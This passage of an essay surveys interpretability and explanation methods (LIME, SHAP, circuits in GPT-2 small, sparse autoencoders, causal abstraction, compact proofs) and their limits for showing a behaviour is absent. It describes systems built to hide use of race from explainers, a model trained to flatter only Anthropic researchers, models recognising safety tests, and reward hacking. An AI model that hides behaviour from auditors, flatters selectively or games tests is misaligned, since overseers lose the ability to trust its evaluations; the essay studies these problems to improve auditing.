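- **Elimination** requires b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The system must reach the same decision after someone removes them.
- **Prob** requires one of the other two rules to hold with a probability above some threshold.

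The spam filter shows how far the first two can come apart. When all the copies count equally, the linear model with three words is

0.25 + 0.2 × urgent + 0.3 × free + 0.3 × prize,

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. This model gives the same verdict as the filter on all eight versions of the email, so it passes map if the output is the verdict. It fails if the output is the probability, because it gives the original email a 105 per cent chance of being spam.

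The explanation "urgent" fails elimination because deleting "free" and "prize" together lowers the score to 0.3, and the filter lets the email through. Deleting only one of them would not change the decision, as with the two balls that hit a window together. This is why the rule covers every set of supposedly irrelevant features. The explanation "free" passes because any email with that word scores at least 0.7. "Prize" passes too, so the test can approve two different explanations of one decision.

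Elimination is closer than map to what people want from an explanation, but it takes a lot of computation. With 30 supposedly irrelevant features, there are more than a billion sets of features to remove, so in practice testers would have to sample them. Sullivan knew of no experimental test of this kind. ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, includes a similar test. It deletes everything outside the explanation at once and measures how much the output changes, but doesn't try removing smaller sets.

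The probabilistic version suits an engineer who is looking for common faults and can tolerate some mistakes. It is less suitable for an applicant, who wants the actual reason for their refusal rather than one that is usually right.

### Low agreement, manipulation and disagreement

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as minimalist idealisations. Part of her evidence is a 2019 comparison by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which the best method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the black box and LIME often scored lower. A method that agrees only 85 per cent of the time does not pass map. But the comparison is weak evidence against LIME in particular, because Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that each explanation holds near one input, so a LIME model that is wrong about distant inputs may still be working as designed.

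The attack that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020 is more damaging. They built systems that based decisions on a sensitive feature such as race, and designed them so that LIME and SHAP would not detect it. Both methods test a system on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. Slack's team added a component that detected such inputs, so the system used race on realistic inputs and a harmless feature on the rest. LIME then attributed the decisions to the harmless feature, because the system used it on most of the inputs LIME tried. Measuring the surrogate's error on those inputs would not have exposed the trick, since the surrogate correctly described the system's behaviour on them.

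A careless elimination test would also fail here, because removing a feature produces another unrealistic input, and the system would again hide its use of race. The tester would have to use realistic cases, for example by comparing the scores of real defendants who differ in race but are alike in age and record.

Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as in multiple-models idealisation, so that each can make up for the weaknesses of the others. Slack's team found that attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, but attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME, so using both gives less protection than two independent methods would. Sullivan adds that this approach needs a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and that several explanations at once can confuse the people who receive them. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to make LIME and SHAP resist the kind of attack Slack's team studied.

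Explanations often conflict even when nobody is trying to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about their work, and 84 per cent said they had come across explanation methods that disagreed. This shows that the problem is familiar, but not whether any of the methods was wrong. With a factor of 0.1, LIME ranks "urgent" first in the spam email, while SHAP ranks "free" and "prize" above it. LIME's ranking is right about how the score responds to small changes, and SHAP's is one reasonable way to divide up the whole score. A user who sees only a ranked list cannot tell which of these it represents.

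*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to remove the conflict between explanation methods by training networks so that the methods agree. Agreement would then be weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because training might make the network easier to explain or might only teach it to satisfy the measure of agreement. To test the explanations, someone would still have to remove the features identified as irrelevant and see whether the network's decisions stayed the same.

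The measurements in this debate date from 2019 to 2022, and many of them concern systems that use tabular data such as criminal records. They are good evidence that the methods can fail badly, but we can't infer from them how often LIME or SHAP would fail on a system deployed today.

### Toy surrogates

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez (2024) defends using a very simple surrogate model of the whole system, such as a short decision tree or list of rules. He compares such surrogates with the toy models of science, such as Schelling's checkerboard. He prefers them to explanations of single decisions, which he thinks are too fragile, partly because two almost identical inputs can receive very different explanations.

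Páez denies that these surrogates are idealisations of the usual kinds. They are not Galilean, because nobody plans to remove the distortions later, and a surrogate without them would be the original system. He says they are not minimalist either, because a minimalist model must contain the true difference-makers, and many surrogates can be equally accurate. He concludes that their value lies in what people can do with them. A toy surrogate should approximate the system reasonably well, and user studies should show that its intended users understand it.

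His argument from the number of surrogates is not decisive, because several surrogates can fit equally well even when there is a fact about what the system depends on. "Free" and "prize" are both good explanations of the blocked email because the filter treats them as substitutes, which anyone can confirm by deleting words. In other cases, several surrogates fit equally well because nobody has run the test that would distinguish them.

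The requirement for user studies is well founded. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have reversed a decision. Only 36 included a user study.

His examples give mixed support. One is a checklist by Jongbin Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Using only age and previous failures to appear in court, it did as well on 165,000 cases as a complex system with 64 features. But Jung's team fitted the checklist to court data, not to the complex system's outputs. The checklist therefore shows that a court could do without the complex system, as Rudin recommends, but reveals little about how that system works.

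A better example is a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from a black box for predicting type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the black box, but people who used it answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a list of rules. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to decide how to change their habits. That is riskier than using it to understand the predictions, because a change that improves a patient's score may not improve their health. Páez accepts that the tree doesn't supply the missing causal knowledge.

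In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez agrees with Rudin about terminology. He argues that a scientific explanation has to be true, so false surrogates don't qualify, and that the field should aim for understanding instead. The two still disagree about whether the surrogates are worth having.

### What would settle the dispute for a given method

The third premise is a claim about what usually happens, so one can test it for a particular method and purpose. The testers should first state the question that the explanation answers, because "urgent" is a reasonable explanation of the filter's score but a bad one of its verdict. They should then take a random sample of real decisions, replace the supposedly irrelevant features with values from other realistic cases, and count how often the decision changes. If none of 300 decisions changes, with several replacements tried for each, they can be fairly confident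 that the explanations fail this test less than one per cent of the time, because a true failure rate of one per cent would produce that result only about 5 per cent of the time.

A random sample may still fail to expose a system designed to pass the test. The testers should therefore also try the method on systems they built themselves, so that they know which factors determine the decisions, and should include some built to hide those factors, as Slack's were. If the method cannot detect race in a system built to use race, its results should not reassure anyone about a system whose workings are unknown.

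The people who receive the explanations need testing as well. One could show the explanation to half of a group and ask everyone to predict what the system would do with altered applications. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, and the accuracy of doctors who work with it, even without reproducing its reasoning. Both effects can be measured, but better diagnoses would not show that doctors understood the system, because an explanation might make them more accurate merely by slowing them down.

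Even if a method passed all this, Rudin could reasonably ask why anyone needs the black box. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Where such rules exist, a court has little reason to use a surrogate, however good. Nobody has a comparably short list of rules for recognising photographs or writing text, so people who use networks for those tasks have more to gain from finding out which surrogates they can rely on.

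## Whether a network divides into parts that matter and parts that do not

To test an explanation of why a filter blocked an email, one can delete words from the email. Someone who has the filter's weights can also delete parts of the filter and see whether it still blocks the email. Minimalists hope to find a few parts that matter and leave out the rest. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice argues that philosophers take such divisions for granted. He lists three assumptions:

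- Target decomposition: one can isolate what the relevant features of the target contribute from what the irrelevant ones contribute.
- Model decomposition: one can isolate what the model's accurate parts contribute from what its inaccurate parts contribute.
- Mapping: the accurate parts of the model correspond to the relevant features of the target, and the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant ones.

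For a network, target decomposition would mean that some components produce the behaviour and the others hardly affect it. A researcher who studies the components that produce the behaviour usually replaces the others with something crude, such as an average. Model decomposition would mean that the researcher's account of the studied components still holds when the others are restored. Mapping would mean that the account describes the components that produce the behaviour, and that the averages misrepresent only components that hardly affect it.

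Rice argues against the second and third assumptions, using the ideal gas law as one example. He thinks nobody can say what would remain of the law without its false assumptions, because the mathematics depends on them. But we can say what remains without at least one of them, the assumption that molecules exert no forces on each other, because the virial expansion includes those forces.

Rice's case against mapping is stronger. Biologists use the Hardy-Weinberg model to calculate how common each combination of two gene variants will be. If 60 per cent of the gene copies in a population are one variant, the model implies that 36 per cent of individuals have two copies of it, 48 per cent have one and 16 per cent have none. The model assumes an infinite population with no selection, mutation or migration, yet chance affects how every real population evolves. A minimalist can reply that chance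 matters little to the proportions in one generation of a large population, but this reply works only for questions about those proportions.

Rice sets aside target decomposition, the idea that a real system divides into parts that matter and parts that do not, because he doesn't want an account of modelling to depend on metaphysical claims about real systems. But researchers can test this idea on a network by removing components and measuring what happens.

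### The heads that choose a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this with GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, on a logarithmic scale. On average the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which makes it about 35 times as probable.

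GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the task in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. A second group uses this to stop the last group from copying "John".
3. The last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

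A head was removed by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

They then set three criteria for a circuit. M is the whole network, C is the circuit with all other heads removed, and F is the average gap between the two names' scores. C∖K is C without the components in the set K.

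- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of components in the circuit.
- Minimality requires that for every component v in the circuit there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Suppose a network has two parts, P and Q, and either alone produces a gap of 4. A circuit containing only P is perfectly faithful. But if we remove P from both the circuit and the network, the circuit's gap falls to 0 while the network's stays at 4, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit containing both parts is complete. It is also minimal, because once Q is gone, removing P lowers the gap from 4 to 0. The removal test had the same difficulty with the two balls that hit a window together. Wang and colleagues deal with it by removing sets of components.

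Faithfulness is a fidelity rule for the output. Minimality is an inclusion rule that excludes components that do nothing. Completeness is partly an inclusion rule, because the circuit must contain whatever the network uses, and partly a fidelity rule for structure, because the circuit must respond to damage as the network does.

The circuit's gap was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the network's. It made the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the full network. Every head passed the minimality test by at least 1 per cent of the network's gap, which is a low standard. The circuit did worse on completeness. The scores were small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a score of 3.09, nearly as large as the circuit's gap.

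GPT-2 small is hard to divide this way partly because some of its heads take over when others are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the gap between the right and wrong names' scores fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name instead. A smaller circuit, without these backup heads or some of the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the network's gap, so anyone who checked only faithfulness would have preferred it to the full circuit.

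Whether the backup heads matter therefore depends on the question. They add little to an explanation of how the undamaged network chooses "Mary", but anyone predicting the effect of an edit has to include them. The layers of ordinary units between the heads are harder to classify, because removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the network unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left these layers running and did not explain them, much as Strevens lets someone explain a nerve impulse without saying how the channels open.

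The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the network finds the right name by ruling out a repeated one, repeating both names should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk, and the network then wrongly preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent before. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result still supports their account. Researchers continue to use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for instance, examines the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

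### How the method of removal changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did. The score fell when they replaced a head's output with its output from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they removed heads at every word instead of only at chosen ones.

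A circuit's score even depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the network's. Suppose the network's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent if the averaging comes first. If the division comes first, the circuit scores 75 per cent on one sentence and 200 per cent on the other, which average 137.5 per cent. On the real sentences, the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the network's own gap is close to zero.

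Researchers have tested small networks compiled from written programs, so that the right circuit was known. One network reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. It uses one of its connections only to find each character's position. If a researcher sets this connection to zero, the network fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the researcher instead substitutes the connection's value from another text, nothing changes, because the character positions are the same in both texts.

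Earlier researchers had used one method to find circuits automatically and another to decide which circuit was correct, so their programs appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the first of these methods for both, all three programs they tested found the correct circuit.

Different ways of ablating a head may well yield different circuits, but this is less alarming given Craver and Kaplan's idea that an explanation accounts for why one thing happens rather than another. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head does, including any contribution to choosing a name over some other word. Replacing the output with its average over sentences with other names keeps that contribution and isolates the choice of "Mary" over "John". The two methods therefore address different questions. The large variation between sentences is more worrying, because it remains after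 a researcher has fixed the question and the method.

### Features that share units

Engineers build networks out of heads and units, but a network's functional parts may not match these. Many units respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping patterns of activity across many units, one pattern for each feature.

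Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two activations. It can represent them as arrows of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and add the arrows of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the sum points along that feature's arrow and replaces negative results with zero.

| Features present | First activation | Second activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
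|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. Overlap therefore works well for features that seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements when features are rare.

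If this is what large networks do, a researcher has to recover the arrows from the activations. A sparse dictionary, also known as a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that attempts this. It represents a list of activations x as a sum of learned arrows,

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each arrow d has length 1 and each strength f is zero or more. In the simplest version, training minimises

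‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate description. Like LIME's formula, this one combines a fidelity rule with an inclusion rule. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a layer of 512 units and obtained more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text.

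The penalty creates some of the leftover error. If a single feature of strength s is present and the dictionary records it as f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.2, the dictionary records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and omits one of strength 0.08. The leftover error therefore includes part of every strong feature and all of every faint one. Some newer dictionaries avoid shrinking the strong features by keeping a fixed number of the strongest, but they still drop the others.

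Dictionaries also miss features that are too rare. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could name all the London boroughs, but that they could find features for only about 60 per cent of them in a dictionary of 34 million. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the dictionaries' error from the original activations with a linear formula, so the error is not random noise. Larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones.

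A dictionary divides a network's activations into features and a remainder, but the remainder includes information that affects the network's behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that when they passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

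### Replacement models and their error terms

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced all the layers of ordinary units in a language model with features trained to reproduce those layers' outputs. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Researchers can run this replacement model in place of the original. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

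To explain a particular answer, researchers build a local replacement model for that one prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how this model adds the reconstruction error back to the features' output, which restores the original output of every layer. The model also holds each head's attention to each word fixed. The researchers can then draw a graph of how each feature influenced later features and the answer. The errors appear in the graph as separate nodes, and the *circuit-tracer* software also calculates their influence.

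The local model's perfect match on its prompt is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the researchers added a term equal to the error. McMullin distrusted such corrections. But showing the errors in the graph is much better than hiding them. If a third of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, a reader knows that the features leave at least that much unexplained. The local model also holds attention fixed, which is easier to overlook. A graph that relies on a head copying "Mary" does not explain why the head copied "Mary" and not "John", which is most of what Wang and colleagues wanted to know.

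Researchers can test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph implies. Such tests can confirm that the features in the graph matter, but they are less informative about what the graph leaves out.

### More than one perfect circuit

A network may contain more than one circuit that reproduces its behaviour without error. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right output every time on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, in terms of logical operations such as "and" and "or". They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places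 where the network might implement them. They found 159 that passed their tests perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once lowered the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

Some of these rivals are more compatible than they look. Suppose half of a network computes XOR as "at least one but not both", the other half computes it as "only the first or only the second", and each half is enough alone. Two researchers who each found a different half would both have a perfect circuit but would disagree about the algorithm. Neither circuit would be complete by Wang's criterion, and applying that criterion would show that the network uses both algorithms. Méloux and colleagues counted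 any circuit that reproduces the output on its own, so redundancy could account for many of the 85.

Other rival descriptions arise from the researcher's vocabulary. A unit might have activation 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. A researcher limited to yes-or-no operations can read the unit as "or" by setting a threshold between 0 and 1, or as "and" by setting it between 1 and 2. A better description is that the unit counts the inputs that are 1. But the rest of the network doesn't always determine which reading to choose, and a researcher who stops at the first one that fits will miss the others.

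Méloux and colleagues ask whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. If researchers only want to predict and control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. But if two explanations disagree about what editing a unit will do, at most one is right, and researchers should make the edit to test them.

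### A key that fits every lock

The tests that start from an algorithm come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. In the basic experiment, a network completes a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". One possible algorithm first records whether the giver is the first or second friend named, then outputs the other friend's name. To test it, a researcher runs the network on a second sentence in which the first friend is the giver, and copies the activations that supposedly record this into the run on the first sentence. If the researcher has found the right activations, the network should now answer "Kristi". The score is the proportion of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

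The record may be spread over many units, so researchers first transform the activations with a mapping that gathers it in one place. They usually allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that does the task if the mapping can be any reversible function.

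Two of the assumptions show why. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input, and for every possible answer, some activations in that layer must lead to it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then work out the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and supply activations that produce the required answer. Because the mapping does the computation, we learn almost nothing about the network from the swap. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the network does the task correctly and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

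Sutter and colleagues did not need the last assumption in their experiments, which used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm for choosing a name perfectly fitted untrained networks, which had random weights and could not do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained network with 410 million weights.

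Sullivan's account of representation, which set no limit on the key, raised the same problem. The obvious reply is to restrict the key, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to linear mappings. However, there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear test may miss it.

In another reply from causal abstraction theorists, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that we should study these questions together with prediction and generalisation. On that approach, a mapping would gain support if it worked on cases unlike those used to find it. Sutter's mappings worked on sentences held back from training, but those had the same structure as the training sentences. A harder test would use new sentence structures, or edits that the researchers never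 made while fitting the mapping.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected to the linear method because a swap can work by activating a pathway that the network normally leaves dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, among other things, that the method still lets people predict and control the network. This is a good defence of using the method for control, but it doesn't show how the network normally gets its answers.

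An untrained network is a useful control. If a mapping fits it as well as it fits the trained network, the fit is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. Simpler mappings became sufficient as the 410-million-weight network trained, so it would help to report how complicated a mapping has to be before and after training.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose a broader standard in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). They suggest judging explanations of networks by a set of virtues drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify different results. They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that changing one part spoils the rest. An unrestricted mapping fails this test badly, because one could fit a different algorithm instead.

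Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how small networks pick the largest of several numbers to write compact proofs that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation generally made the proof shorter or the guaranteed accuracy higher. They also found that small, unstructured errors added up and weakened the guarantees, so the details an explanation omits can matter together even when each matters little alone.

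The list of virtues does not settle how to trade one against another, for example when one circuit is simpler and a rival is more accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that researchers still need a clear definition of simplicity. Modellers who use Weisberg's similarity score must likewise judge such trade-offs themselves. The list is more useful for finding a neglected weakness in an explanation than for choosing between two good ones.

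### Training the network to be simple

All of these researchers looked for a simple description of a finished network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, because they worry that circuits made from dictionary features partly reflect the dictionary. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

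They then gave the networks 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when everything else was replaced by averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

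One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's activation to the end of the text. A diagram of the circuit needs only nine connections, but its four main components have 41 in total, so even this circuit is not isolated from the rest of the network.

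A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. If it treated a list as nested when open brackets made up more than 15 per cent of the text, it would get a nested list of ten tokens right, because two open brackets would be 20 per cent. It would wrongly treat a nested list of 40 tokens as flat, because two open brackets would be only 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake on long lists, and the circuit, the complete network and ordinary networks of similar ability all made it. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the circuit was used to predict a fault that the original task had not exposed.

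The sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the networks worse at predicting code. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such networks will ever match the most capable systems. More complicated tasks also had messier circuits, in which several components shared a concept and served other functions.

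*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. This inflates the overall proportion, so the figure for nonzero weights is the one that matters. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9 per cent of the weights count as explained before anyone has looked at the nonzero ones.

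Most people want to understand the networks they already use. For them, a sparse network is a model of an ordinary one, and somebody has to show that the two work alike. Gao and colleagues began to test this by training a sparse network together with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary four-layer network. They changed the sparse network's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary network, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar edit, to whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The translators were close to linear, so they could do little of the computing themselves, which weakens Sutter's objection here. But the researchers tested only these two edits on one small network, and they had trained the sparse network to match it.

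## Whether a simple model can show that a behaviour is absent

Gao and colleagues showed that their sparse network contains a circuit for closing quotation marks by finding, describing and removing it. To show that the network contains no circuit for inserting security holes into code, they would need to know something about every part they had not explained. People who ask whether an AI system is safe usually want a claim of absence like this one. Minimal models are weak evidence for such claims because they leave out whatever rarely matters, and a dangerous behaviour may occur only rarely.

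A partial model can still support a claim of absence if we know the most that the omitted parts could contribute. The loan scorer gives an applicant 3a + b + 0.2c + ab points, and the bank accepts anyone with 3 or more. Suppose a researcher has worked out only the first term, 3a, but knows that the rest never adds more than 2.2 points. An applicant without a steady income gets nothing from the first term, so their total cannot exceed 2.2. The researcher can conclude that the bank never accepts such an applicant.

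For a claim of absence, the fidelity rule has to limit the largest error, because the average error can be tiny even when the explanation omits an important behaviour. Suppose somebody tampers with the scorer so that it adds 5 points for applicants with a certain surname, about one in 10,000. This raises the average score by only 0.0005 points, so an explanation that ignored it would look almost perfect, yet everyone with that surname would get a loan. Most measures of how well an explanation matches a network are averages, including the 87 per cent for the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small.

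### What testing alone can rule out

Testers who know nothing about a network's internal workings can still run it many times and look for failures. If it fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 trials, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05.

If a system passes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03 per cent. At 100 million uses a day, a rate within that bound could produce up to about 30,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show this. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 trials, and would then fail about 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need about 300 million trials without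 a failure, equal to three days of use.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but METR's results suggest that repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, the 10,000 trials might be 100 scenarios run 100 times each, where the scenario alone determines whether the system fails. The testers would then have 100 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 3 per cent, or three million failures a day.

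The trials must also resemble ordinary use. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. Testers who never claimed to work at Anthropic could run a billion trials without seeing the flattery.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in 2025, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero when Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the network's activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted that direction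 while the network ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. We can't take either number as the rate in ordinary use, because the model recognised the tests in the first case and the subtraction may have had other effects in the second.

Unrealistic tests do not always mislead. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied automated tests for reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score a task instead of doing the task. In their study, 4.6 per cent of the test transcripts passed for real use. Supplying instructions, tools and code from real deployments raised this to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about tests for reward hacking, though most of the improved transcripts still did not pass for real use.

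### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody tries. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, trained from different starting weights to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can try all 16,777,216 possible inputs, and on average the networks got 99.92 per cent of them right. Trying every input proves a network's accuracy, but the proof is very long. It would be impossible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

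Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks find the largest number. An attention head attends most to large numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in an input of 50 and three 49s, the 50 receives about 53 per cent of the attention.

To turn this account into a proof, they had to assume that the parts it leaves unexplained take whatever values would do the most harm, rather than replace those parts with averages. If the account implies that the right answer beats its rivals by 5 points, and the unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 2, then the network gives the right answer.

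They wrote 102 kinds of proof, which rely on the account to different degrees. One uses the network's structure to show that checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. Shorter proofs also treat numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst case for that group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Values left unexplained | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
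| Try every input | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

The third column shows how many numbers someone would still have to look up or measure to know exactly what the network does, even if the explanation is right. As the proof relies more on the explanation, it gets shorter and its guarantee gets weaker. These results quantify a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity that philosophers usually describe only in words. The networks gave wrong answers to about 13,000 inputs on average, whereas the 95.3 per cent guarantee allows about 790,000 and the 70.2 per cent guarantee allows about five million.

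Some of the proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number. Proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks in which this was closer to true.

Small errors weaken these guarantees so much because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and ten unexplained parts can each change the lead by up to 1. If the parts are unrelated, their effects mostly cancel and the total seldom exceeds 4, so the network is nearly always right. But in the worst case all ten reduce the lead at once, by 10 points in total, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they separately simplified the tables of weights that together determine attention. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suggest that future work might assume typical errors instead.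 That would give more useful numbers, but it could miss a mechanism in which the errors do add up, such as one planted deliberately.

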